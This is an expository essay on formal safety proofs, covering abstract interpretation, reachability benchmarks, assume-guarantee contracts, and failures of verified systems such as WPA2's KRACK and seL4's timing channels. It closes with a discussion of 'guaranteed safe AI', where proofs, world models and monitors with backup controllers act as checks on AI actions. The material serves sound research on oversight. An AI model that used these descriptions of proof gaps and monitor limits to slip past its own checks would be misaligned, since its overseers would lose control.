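When Fast Downward found no way to heat the soup, it had in effect proved that no sequence of actions in its description led to hot soup. A safety proof has the same form. It shows that no sequence of events in a world model leads to an unsafe state, such as a robot hitting a shut door. Let R be the set of reachable states, meaning all the states that the modelled system can get into from its possible starting states. If Bad is the set of unsafe states, the proof establishes that

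R ∩ Bad = ∅

In words, no state the model can reach is unsafe. Whether the real system is also safe depends on how its reachable states compare with the model's.

### Too few possibilities or too many

Default closure, as in the closed-world assumption and circumscription, means ruling out a possibility because nothing stated mentions it. Suppose a robot pushes an unlocked door and immediately drives forward. If locks are the only obstacles in its model, the door always opens, so the reachable states include no collision and the safety proof succeeds. But if the real door is wedged shut, the robot hits it. The model's reachable set was too small because it left out this unsafe state.

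Over-approximation makes the opposite error, because the model includes every real behaviour and perhaps some that cannot happen. The weaker rule about doors, that an unlocked door may or may not open, is an example. Under that rule, the robot that drives forward without looking can collide in the model, so the proof correctly fails. If the robot instead waits until a sensor shows an open door, the proof succeeds, provided the sensor is right.

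This second proof is progress on the qualification problem because nobody has to list the obstacles. But it works only for obstacles whose sole effect is to keep the door shut. It doesn't cover a sofa that topples onto the robot, for example, because the model leaves out that effect.

Over-approximation is sound for safety proofs because if R_real ⊆ R_model and R_model ∩ Bad = ∅, then R_real ∩ Bad = ∅. Certain answers in databases rely on the same reasoning, since they are correct however one fills in the nulls. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, write that it is always sound to consider more executions and environments than actually occur, but that one must never omit any, "even rare events".

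Extra possibilities do not help to show that something can happen, so the weaker rule could not prove that the robot can get out in a fire. Such a proof needs an under-approximation, a description that includes only behaviours that can occur. Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic (2020) uses under-approximation to find bugs in programs. *Mizzle* (2026) explains that under-approximation justifies a tool that reports only genuine bugs.

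| How the model compares with the system | "No unsafe state is reachable" | "This unsafe state is reachable" |
|---|---|---|
| includes every real behaviour, perhaps others | carries over to the system | may be false of the system |
| includes only real behaviours, perhaps not all | may be false of the system | carries over to the system |
| omits some real behaviours and adds others | may be false of the system | may be false of the system |

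The closed model of the wedged door belongs in the last row because it omits the shut door that the robot will meet and includes an open door that it won't. Testing belongs in the second row because it covers only real executions, but not all of them.

### Analysing a loop with intervals

Programs usually have too many reachable states to list. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general theory of how to over-approximate them, called abstract interpretation. The analysis replaces sets of concrete states with simpler abstract descriptions, such as intervals. Two maps connect them:

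- α turns a set of concrete states into its best abstract description. For example, α({2, 5, 9}) = [2, 9].
- γ turns an abstract description into the set of all concrete states that fit it. For whole numbers, γ([2, 9]) = {2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9}.

Going from {2, 5, 9} to [2, 9] and back adds five numbers but loses none. In general, the maps must satisfy

α(T) ⊑ a if and only if T ⊆ γ(a)

for every set of states T and description a, where ⊑ means "at least as precise as". Mathematicians call such a pair of maps a Galois connection.

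The analysis also needs an abstract version of each program step. If F gives the states that can follow a set of states, its abstract version F♯ is sound if

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a))

for every a. The abstract step may add states but must not lose any. Suppose the analysis finds a description a that covers all the starting states and that F♯ does not enlarge. Every execution then starts inside γ(a) and stays there, so γ(a) contains every reachable state. If γ(a) contains no unsafe state, the program is safe.

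A short program shows how this works:

1. Set x to 1.
2. While x is less than 100, add 2 to x.
3. Compute 1 / (x − 100).

The unsafe event is division by zero. The analysis looks for an interval that contains every value x can have when the program tests whether x is less than 100.

| Stage | Interval for x at the loop test |
|---|---|
| start | [1, 1] |
| after one pass | [1, 3] |
| after two passes | [1, 5] |
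| widening | [1, ∞) |
| tightening | [1, 101] |

Continuing one pass at a time would take 50 passes here and would never end for a loop without a limit. Widening avoids this by using infinity in place of a bound that keeps growing. The resulting interval, [1, ∞), is sound but imprecise, so the analysis runs the loop once more from there. The program adds 2 only if x is at most 99, so x cannot exceed 101, and the interval shrinks to [1, 101].

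When the loop ends, x is at least 100, so the analysis places it in [100, 101]. Then x − 100 is in [0, 1], and because this range includes zero, the analysis reports a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm, because x takes only odd values when the program runs and is 101 when the loop ends, so the program divides by 1. An analysis that also records whether x is odd would rule out 100 and prove the program safe.

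Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* that false alarms are unavoidable in general. No automatic method can settle every question about every program, so a method that never misses an error must sometimes warn about errors that cannot occur. Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms by choosing descriptions better suited to their kind of program. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes a tool that does this for control software. In November 2003, Astrée analysed the Airbus A340's 132,000-line primary flight-control program in 80 minutes and proved, with no false alarms, that it contained no run-time errors such as division by zero or numerical overflow. A tool that raised one false alarm for every hundred operations would give engineers 1,000 warnings to check in a program with 100,000 operations.

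Software has an advantage over the physical world here because the hardware limits which inputs it can receive. Bertrane and colleagues note that an analysis can allow an input, such as a voltage, to take any value that fits in the hardware register that holds it. This list of values is complete, because even a faulty sensor or an unforeseen cause can only produce a value that fits. The aircraft may still be unsafe, since a program can run without errors and steer the wrong way in response to a false reading.

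### A vehicle that has to stop

The same method applies to physical systems. The modeller writes equations for how the state changes and adds disturbances, which are unknown influences that can take any value within stated bounds. A program then computes a set that contains every state the system could reach under any permitted disturbance.

Braking is a simple case. A vehicle that travels at speed *v* and brakes with deceleration *a* stops after *v*²/2*a*.

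| Case | Speed (m/s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact values | 10 | 5 | 10 m |
| bounded uncertainty | 9.5 to 10.5 | 4 to 6 | at most 13.8 m |
| ice | 10 | 2 | 25 m |

For the bounded case, the worst combination is the highest speed with the weakest braking, which gives 10.5²/8 ≈ 13.78 m. Any rounding must be upward, because 13.7 m would be too short. The result still holds if the deceleration changes during the stop, because every metre of braking reduces *v*² by at least 8.

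If there is a wall 12 m ahead, it can be proved in the model with exact values that the vehicle stops in time, but a vehicle going slightly faster with slightly worse brakes does not. The model with bounds correctly gives no proof. If the wall is 15 m ahead, it can be proved in both models that the vehicle stops in time, but on ice it hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s. The model with bounds over-approximates the system on dry roads, where the bounds hold, but not on ice.

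The modeller could extend the range of decelerations to include ice. With a lower limit of 2 m/s², the guaranteed distance rises to 27.6 m, and the vehicle has to leave that much room on dry roads too, unless it can tell them from icy ones. Oil or a brake failure might call for an even lower limit. If the limit is zero, the vehicle may never stop, so the model can't guarantee any stopping distance.

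Verification languages often include a step, sometimes called "havoc", that gives a variable an arbitrary value. It lets a modeller allow for any influence on that variable, but the value can be left unrestricted only if the machine has some action that is safe whatever happens. This worked for the door because a door can only be open or shut, and the robot has a safe response to both, since it can stay where it is if the door is shut. A moving vehicle has no safe response to zero deceleration, so the modeller has to restrict the arbitrary value, for example to between 4 and 6, and the restriction can be false.

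### What current proofs allow for

The annual ARCH competition compares tools that prove safety, for example by computing reachable sets. Its reports state exactly which disturbances each benchmark permits. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) present the results for nonlinear systems in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. In one benchmark, a car must follow a planned path without hitting obstacles or leaving the road. Its acceleration may differ from the commanded value by up to 0.3 m/s² at any moment, and its measured position may be wrong by 2 mm in each direction. Three tools reported a proof: JuliaReach in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and DynIbex in 573.

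These bounds are narrow. In the braking example, going from a dry road to ice reduces the deceleration by 3 m/s², ten times the permitted disturbance. A position error of 2 mm is also optimistic for a car in traffic.

The three proofs also differ in what they cover. The benchmark lets disturbances change arbitrarily over time, but JuliaReach does not support this, so it treats each one as an unknown constant. That can exclude real behaviours. For example, pushes timed to a child's swing send it much higher than a steady push of the same strength. JuliaReach's result is therefore weaker than the benchmark requires, although the results table marks all three as verified.

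In another benchmark, a spacecraft approaching a space station aborts at an unknown time between minutes 120 and 150, then drifts without control. It must not hit the station before minute 200. CORA, JuliaReach and DynIbex completed the computation in 37, 61 and 141 seconds. Ariadne could not finish because the unknown abort time produced too many trajectories for it to follow. The analysis covers every abort time in the window, but it does not show whether an abort outside it, such as at minute 100, would be safe.

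*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers systems controlled by neural networks. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car travels at about 30 m/s, between 79 and 100 m behind another car, which suddenly brakes. CORA took about three seconds to prove that the network keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The initial speeds and positions can vary, but the lead car's braking command is always −2 m/s², so the proof doesn't cover a driver who brakes at 5 m/s².

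One benchmark, based on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, explicitly includes human choices. Every second, a neural network gives the pilot an instruction such as "do not climb", and the pilot complies using one of up to three accelerations. Whichever accelerations the pilot chooses, the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten time steps. For tools that could not handle all the combinations efficiently, the organisers also allowed two simpler tests, in which the pilot always chooses either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The results for the tool CORA depend on the initial vertical speed.

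| Initial vertical speed in the benchmark | Pilot takes the middle option | Pilot takes the worst option |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | proved safe | proved safe |
| −22.5 | proved safe | violation found |
| −25.5 | violation found | violation found |
| −28.5 | violation found | violation found |

At −22.5, the proof depends entirely on how the pilot responds. Even at −19.5, CORA checked only two ways of flying. A pilot who mixes the options could receive different instructions and reach states that neither test covers. The tests also leave out pilots who ignore the instructions.

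Over-approximation can also make proofs fail. For a spacecraft-docking benchmark with a neural network, the system looked stable in CORA's simulations, but the reachable set CORA computed "explodes over time", so it could neither prove safety nor find a violation. The small amounts that the tool adds for safety at each step had built up until the set was useless. For a network that balances a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only after the range of each of the four starting values was reduced to 40% of its original width. The results table marks this benchmark as verified, with an asterisk, but the proof covers only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original set of starting states.

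Shrinking the starting set makes a proof easier by removing possibilities, as default closure does. The difference is that the report states the reduction, so a reader can see which starting states remain unproved.

### Writing the assumption into the theorem

An over-approximation includes every behaviour of a model of the real system, so the proof carries over to the system itself only if the model is complete. The equations for the car in traffic, for example, have no variable for a burst tyre. Computing a larger reachable set from the same equations would cover a burst only if it acted like a disturbance within the bounds. Someone has to judge whether the variables and bounds are enough, and that judgement cannot be checked mathematically.

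The modeller can state the judgement as a premise. "The vehicle stops within 13.8 m" is false on ice. "If the speed is at most 10.5 m/s and the deceleration is at least 4 m/s², the vehicle stops within 13.8 m" is true everywhere, including on ice, where its condition isn't met. The conditional version is less reassuring, but an engineer reading it knows to measure the road's grip.

A more general theorem would state that, for any positive *a*, a vehicle with initial speed *v* whose deceleration never falls below *a* stops within a distance of *v*²/2*a*. This also covers ice, provided someone supplies the right value of *a*. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can produce proofs of this sort. In a chemistry benchmark in the 2026 competition, one symbolic proof covered all three required settings and every other choice of the reaction constants, while the other participating tools analysed each setting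 separately.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the role of such premises into a formula. Simplified slightly, it is

(the model satisfies Ĝ) ∧ A ⇒ (the real system satisfies G)

Ĝ is the guarantee proved for the model, G is the corresponding claim about the real system in its surroundings, and A is the set of assumptions that connect the two. If A is false, Ĝ is still a theorem about the model, but it gives no reason to believe G.

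One review covered 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time checks for machines that combine software with physical parts. It identified 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, each with one or more labels. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels. Over half of the assumption labels concerned the model itself, such as its mathematical form or accuracy, while only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Assumptions about human behaviour were also rare.

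A proof that a robot never drives into a shut door depends on its door sensor working correctly, so it is worrying if papers seldom state such conditions. The survey's percentages may exaggerate how often these conditions are missing, because some papers build perception or timing into a larger model instead of stating a separate assumption. The survey also covered only a selection of papers and excluded some fields, including security and human-robot interaction.

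Li and colleagues left out assumptions that nobody could test, such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably". This resembles McCarthy's condition that a boat works "unless something prevents it". Either phrase can serve as a premise in a proof, but an engineer cannot check whether it holds. By contrast, one paper in the survey assumed that in any *m* consecutive measurements at most *k* are missing. A program can count missing measurements and raise an alarm when they exceed the limit.

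Some testable premises are hard to test in time. The most direct way to measure the available deceleration is to brake, but a vehicle that starts braking 13.8 m from a wall will detect the ice too late. It would need to test the road earlier or rely on indirect evidence, such as the temperature, which introduces another assumption.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers use assume-guarantee contracts to keep track of premises in systems with many parts. A contract for a component consists of an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G about its behaviour. If C is the set of behaviours that the component allows, it satisfies the contract when

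C ∩ A ⊆ G

A component satisfies the contract if every one of its behaviours that is consistent with the assumption also meets the guarantee. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses essentially this definition for software components. The contract requires nothing of the component when the assumption is false.

The vehicle could have three contracts, all for stationary obstacles:

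| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| camera | clear air | reports every obstacle while it is at least 20 m away |
| controller | a report at least 20 m before the obstacle | applies the brakes within 0.5 seconds |
| brakes | speed at most 10.5 m/s, deceleration at least 4 m/s² | stop the vehicle within 13.8 m |

An engineer can combine these contracts without examining how each component works. At 10.5 m/s, the vehicle travels 5.25 m before it starts to brake, then at most 13.8 m while braking. The total is at most 19.05 m, so it stops almost a metre short of the obstacle. The camera's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption, so the combined contract no longer needs that assumption. The assumptions about the air, the speed and the deceleration remain, and somebody outside the system has to establish them.

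Software can do this bookkeeping for larger systems. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses contracts to trace faults and builds on Pacti, an open-source Python package that computes the contract of a whole system from those of its parts. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) address how to compute the contracts themselves.

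Contracts make stated assumptions easy to find, but they don't reveal missing ones. In the example, hard braking could tip the vehicle's nose down and point the camera at the road. No contract connects the brakes with the camera, so combining the contracts would not expose the problem.

The camera's contract also needs the assumption that no obstacle first appears less than 20 m ahead. If somebody drops a crate into the lane 10 m ahead, no camera could have reported it at 20 m, however clear the air was. Pacti could combine the three contracts correctly with or without this assumption, so an engineer has to notice that it is missing.

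## Failures of verified systems outside their assumptions

Engineers can miss an assumption like the one about the dropped crate even when a computer has checked every step of a proof. Researchers have tested or attacked several verified systems and traced the failures to their sources. A failure can mean that the theorem is false, that one of its premises is false, or that the theorem covers less than people thought.

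### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and should keep working when messages are lost or a machine crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. IronFleet and Verdi keep matching copies of data on several servers. Chapar also stores data on several servers but has a weaker guarantee, roughly that nobody sees a reply without being able to see the message it answers.

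The proofs covered the protocols the servers use to coordinate and the code that implements them. They relied on assumptions about the network, the disks and the "shim layer", a small amount of unverified code that connects the verified code to the operating system.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, then ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it, and they found 16 bugs in all.

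| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| shim layer | 11 | Chapar applied the same update twice |
| verification tools | 3 | a build tool accepted any program if the prover crashed |
| specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let one request take effect twice |

Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer sent updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make an old value overwrite a newer one, so a user could see a reply without the message it answered. The developers responded that Chapar's guarantee holds if the network has the properties stated in the proof. This is correct, but the theorem did not apply to the real network because it lacked those properties.

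Verdi could lose data because of a false assumption about disks. When saving its regular snapshots, its shim layer erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed the data. Verdi could also crash while running code generated from its verified part. The proof established what one function computed but not how much memory it needed, and the function ran out of memory when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

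The specification bug in IronFleet was an omission rather than a false premise. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable its protection against repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include such protection. The theorem was true, but anyone who expected it to guarantee that protection was mistaken.

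The build tool's bug was more serious in principle. If the prover crashed, perhaps because it ran out of memory, the tool reported success even for a program containing an assertion that is always false. The tool bugs did not make IronFleet's servers misbehave, but they could have led a developer to believe that a faulty server had been proved correct.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols. They also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warned against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. Finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is still good evidence for verification, because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. IronFleet,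 which had the least unverified code of the three, also had no shim-layer bugs.

The study covered only three systems. It left out the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers, so it cannot show how often those components fail. But the faulty connecting parts were usually only a few hundred lines long, and a testing toolkit aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

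Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, had already tested a different kind of verified system, a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each with a single correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers.

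CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. The proof did not cover the front end, which prepares the C program for the verified stages. Yang and colleagues found six bugs there that silently produced wrong code. For example, CompCert's output could treat −1 as greater than a value that was always 0 or 1. If the front end changes a program's meaning, the compiled code can be wrong even when the verified stages translate correctly.

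Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One of the processor's instructions contains a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768, but the model omitted this limit. CompCert therefore generated an instruction containing −44,432, which the real processor could not encode. The assembler, which converts instructions into binary code, rejected it. CompCert's developers had relied on this check, but it was outside the proof.

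Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it run faster, after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in these stages. The result covers only the parts of C that Csmith generated, which excluded floating-point numbers, recursion and dynamic memory. Within those limits, it is strong evidence that the proof prevented a kind of bug that ordinary testing had failed to remove from the other compilers.

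Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover the number conversions that had caused errors in the front end. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

### A secure handshake and a reused number

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. A device and an access point carry out a "handshake" to agree on a secret key, then use the key to encrypt their messages. In 2005, researchers published a proof that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure if the device never uses the same number twice with the same key. The device is supposed to ensure this with a counter that goes up with every message.

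In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset the counter, so the device reused old numbers and the attacker could decrypt some of its messages. The attacker did not learn the key or forge the handshake, so the handshake properties proved in 2005 still held. The proof did not model when a device installs a key or what happens to the counter when it does.

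*Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) attributes the oversight to people having analysed the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently not the connection between them. In assume-guarantee terms, the encryption assumed that its nonces would never repeat, but the handshake did not guarantee this, so each component's proof could be correct even though the combined system was insecure.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, identified three simplifications in the 2005 analysis, any one of which was enough to hide the attack:

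- It did not explicitly consider the properties of the encryption.
- It included only one of the protocol's counters and assumed that this counter always increases.
- It treated the handshake as a fixed sequence of steps, leaving out the repetitions that the standard allows.

The first repairs also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens had argued only informally that their countermeasures would work, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 they found new variants of the attack that got around both.

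Cremers and colleagues then built a larger model that included the handshake, the encryption, key updates and a power-saving mode. The model made the encryption weaker than it really is by letting an attacker who saw a number reused learn the key outright, so a proof of secrecy in the model has to rule out reuse. Without the patches, the model reproduced the known attacks. With two of the patches, an automated prover established that the keys stay secret and that the handshake confirms both identities. The proof needed about 70 intermediate results, and Cremers (2020) put the whole project at around 12 person-months.

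This model covers a large class of attacks, including ones that nobody has tried. But it describes the protocol's design, and products can depart from it. Researchers later found that some Wi-Fi chips kept sending encrypted messages after a device had disconnected, contrary to what the standard leads one to expect. Cremers and colleagues also left out side channels, which are unintended ways for information to leak. They neither proved nor disproved that a device can be made to reinstall a group key, which protects messages sent to several devices at once.

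### The seL4 kernel and its list of assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that controls what other programs can do. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code matches its specification, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of caches and the hardware were correct. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where the project was based, announced a further theorem about seL4's ability to control the flow of information between programs. The announcement stated that the theorem did not cover timing channels, which leak information through how long something takes.

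seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains the premises to outside readers. They include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and the correct loading of the kernel by about 1,200 lines of boot code. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or must not misbehave, since one could overwrite the kernel. The account of virtual memory, which keeps programs apart, relies on people having identified all the necessary conditions. The page admits that "our machine-checked proof doesn't force us to be complete at this point".

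The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel through which information can travel. According to the page, this assumption is known to be false, so the proof shows only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model.

A processor cache keeps recently used data close to the processor so that the next access is faster. If two programs share a cache, one can learn something about the other's memory use by timing its own work. The Spectre attacks used timing channels to carry secrets between programs that were supposed to be isolated. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) acknowledged that seL4's verification had no concept of time and so could not cover such leaks.

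The 2013 theorem explicitly excluded timing channels, so they do not refute it. But they show that a correct proof of confidentiality may not be enough to keep a secret. WPA2's users had less warning, because the missing condition concerned a connection that apparently nobody had examined.

### Adding time to the model

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) designed changes to seL4 that would stop programs from affecting one another's speed. The modified kernel clears a core's caches whenever it switches between protected groups of programs, and makes every switch take the same time. It also gives each group its own part of any larger shared cache and its own copy of the kernel. But on mainstream x86 and Arm processors, no documented instruction could clear some of the internal state that affects speed, so software alone could not close every timing channel. Another team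 later added such an instruction to an open-source processor, which eliminated all known timing channels on that processor and increased the chip's area by about 0.4%.

Heiser and colleagues proposed a way to prove that no timing leak remains without knowing the exact duration of every instruction, which processor makers do not publish. They treat the duration as an unknown but fixed function of the processor's internal state. If no other group of programs can influence the parts of the state that the duration depends on, none can influence the duration, whatever the function is.

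Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, found that over-approximation works for safety proofs but may not be enough to prove secrecy. For example, if a specification allows a function to return any whole number, a program that always returns a secret number satisfies the specification but leaks the secret.

Buckley and colleagues therefore over-approximated the set of memory addresses that a program might use, then proved their result for every sequence of accesses within that set. Under their theorem, one group of programs cannot learn about another through these timing channels, provided that the system keeps its accesses within the permitted set and the hardware meets certain requirements. They had not yet connected this theorem to the existing seL4 proofs, which run to more than a million lines.

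The enlarged model also assumes that the processor can clear or divide up all the internal state that affects timing, and that its mechanisms for doing so work. This is explanation closure applied to time, since it requires a complete list of what can change a program's speed. The kernel's proof cannot establish that the list is complete, and the chip's designer is in the best position to check it. Buckley and colleagues also assumed a single core and left out competition for memory bandwidth, as well as physical signals such as temperature and power use.

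The work was still under way in 2026. Sison (2026) wrote that it relied entirely on the new contract between hardware and software, and that developers reading seL4's manual would expect somewhat more than anyone had proved. In September, *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) described new mechanisms for one-way communication between protected groups and discussed the next steps towards verifying them.

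### Which assumptions have gone away

Some assumptions can be permanently removed. seL4's developers no longer have to trust the compiler on some processors, because an automatic tool checks the compiled kernel against the C code. They have also proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to a detailed specification, and they see no obstacle in theory to removing the other specific assumptions about low-level code. However, Sillitoe's *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis* (2026) still lists unverified initialisation code, abstractly modelled caches and unfinished multicore verification among seL4's limitations.

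Proving stronger properties requires further assumptions. Proving that the kernel keeps information secret required a complete list of information channels, which was not needed to prove that its code matches its specification. Adding timing to that list then required a new contract with the hardware. Enlarging the model has repeatedly ruled out whole classes of failure, but it has not captured everything that matters in any of these cases.

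*What the Proofs Assume* argues that proofs will always rest on some assumptions about the physical world, which people must check by other means. For example, if a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. The list of assumptions for seL4 covers this case by assuming that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. An engineer can check part of that assumption, such as whether the chip is running within its rated conditions, but the assumption also excludes every hardware fault that nobody has thought of.

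## World models for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers propose that an AI system should act only after a computer has proved that the action is acceptably safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described three parts that such a system needs besides the AI itself:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
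- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks what the network proposes to do. If *a* is a proposed action and δ is the highest acceptable probability of harm, the verifier has to establish that

P(harm | *a*) ≤ δ

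The probability P comes from the world model, so a dangerous action can pass if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that matter to the specification, and to over-approximate them where feasible. In McCarthy's boat example, the model would have to cover the hawk.

### Six levels of world model

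Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if somebody succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none; the assumptions are implicit in the AI's training data |
| 1 | a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
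| 3 | one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | a model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics |
| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 4 would replace an engineer's judgement with a proof. A sound abstraction over-approximates the underlying physics. Dalrymple and colleagues consider current physics completely accurate in some domains, and they would also require the system to stay within those domains. They expect the computation to be immensely difficult. Even with unlimited computing power, somebody would still have to supply the starting state, or a set of starting states that includes the real one, because the laws of physics alone do not determine whether there is a sofa behind the robot's door.

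Level 5 avoids this problem but rules out most useful claims about the physical world, such as that an unlocked door will open, because they do not hold in all possible worlds. A claim that a program sorts every list correctly can still qualify.

One system can use models at several levels, with a stronger model for its sensors than for the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues place handwritten models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because engineers rarely prove that such models follow from physics, and level 5 has no world model.

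"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers separately, from 0 to 10, and argues that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where a test can measure how much of the state space it has covered. Level 9 requires a sound limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. If a level 10 proof relied on a level 1 simulator, people could easily check the proof but couldn't tell whether the simulator was right.

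### Uncertainty without probabilities

A world model can base the probability of rain on past weather, but a probability that somebody will wedge a door open next Tuesday is harder to justify. For people and other complex systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours, each of which may involve chance. The verifier then has to check whether the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

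Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities "Knightian". Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, wants a modelling language that can express both Knightian uncertainty and ordinary probabilities. One way to do this is to use a set of probability distributions and require an action to be safe enough under all of them. If 𝒫 is the set, the condition becomes

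max P(harm | *a*) ≤ δ, taken over every P in 𝒫

Suppose the robot has to leave a burning building by one of two doors, and its specification permits at most a 20% chance that the door it chooses is blocked. A caretaker keeps the front door clear when on duty, but nobody knows how likely the caretaker is to be there.

| Exit | Blocked if the caretaker is on duty | Blocked if not | Equal-weight average | Worst case |
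|---|---|---|---|---|
| front door | 1% | 30% | 15.5% | 30% |
| side door | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Averaging the two distributions with equal weights favours the front door and puts its risk within the 20% limit, but those weights are a guess. The worst-case rule rejects the front door and accepts the side door. It guarantees a risk of at most 18% however likely the caretaker is to be on duty, because the side door has the same risk under any weighted average of the two distributions.

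If the caretaker is nearly always there, this caution makes the robot give up a door that is almost never blocked. The guarantee also depends on which distributions are in the set. Adding one in which both doors are always blocked would make every exit unacceptable, but leaving it out means assuming that this cannot happen. The same difficulty arises with human behaviour. If the set includes everything a person might do after reading a chatbot's answer, almost no answer is provably harmless.

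### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made stronger claims in 2023, when they called provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that engineers start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. Engineers would then combine these parts into larger systems and prove those correct too.

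Critics reply that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or a complete description of any real starting state. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell with a deliberately minimal set of genes. Predicting a new virus's effect on a person this way would mean simulating trillions of far more complex cells, perhaps for years.

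Defenders answer that a safety proof doesn't need exact predictions. For example, a model can include an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without specifying its exact value. This is a good answer to the demand for complete initial data, as the braking vehicle example showed. But the modeller still has to know that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees and that temperature is among the quantities that matter.

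Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies. One is that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. However, an AI needs only one harmful plan that works, and it can correct its model when a step fails. A safety proof requires a model that omits no route to harm, so a model good enough for the AI's plan could exist even if one good enough for the proof does not.

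Their other reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. But it makes explicit only the assumptions that somebody writes down, such as the vehicle's lower limit on deceleration, and not those that nobody has noticed, such as the absence of falling crates.

### Narrow tasks and backup controllers

Critics also say that advocates overrate formal verification, citing simple, well-understood systems to show that it is feasible but powerful general AI to show that it is necessary. Defenders have since conceded part of this. They recommend the approach for electricity grids and supply chains, and do not expect it to make chatbots safe. The 2024 paper had a broader scope, with examples that included a household robot, a medical adviser and an AI that stabilises the climate.

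For a narrow task, the guarantee need not assume that the model is entirely accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system for signs that its model is wrong and handing control to a trustworthy backup if they appear. A self-driving car, for instance, cannot safely switch off its controller in traffic, so the backup has to bring it to a safe state.

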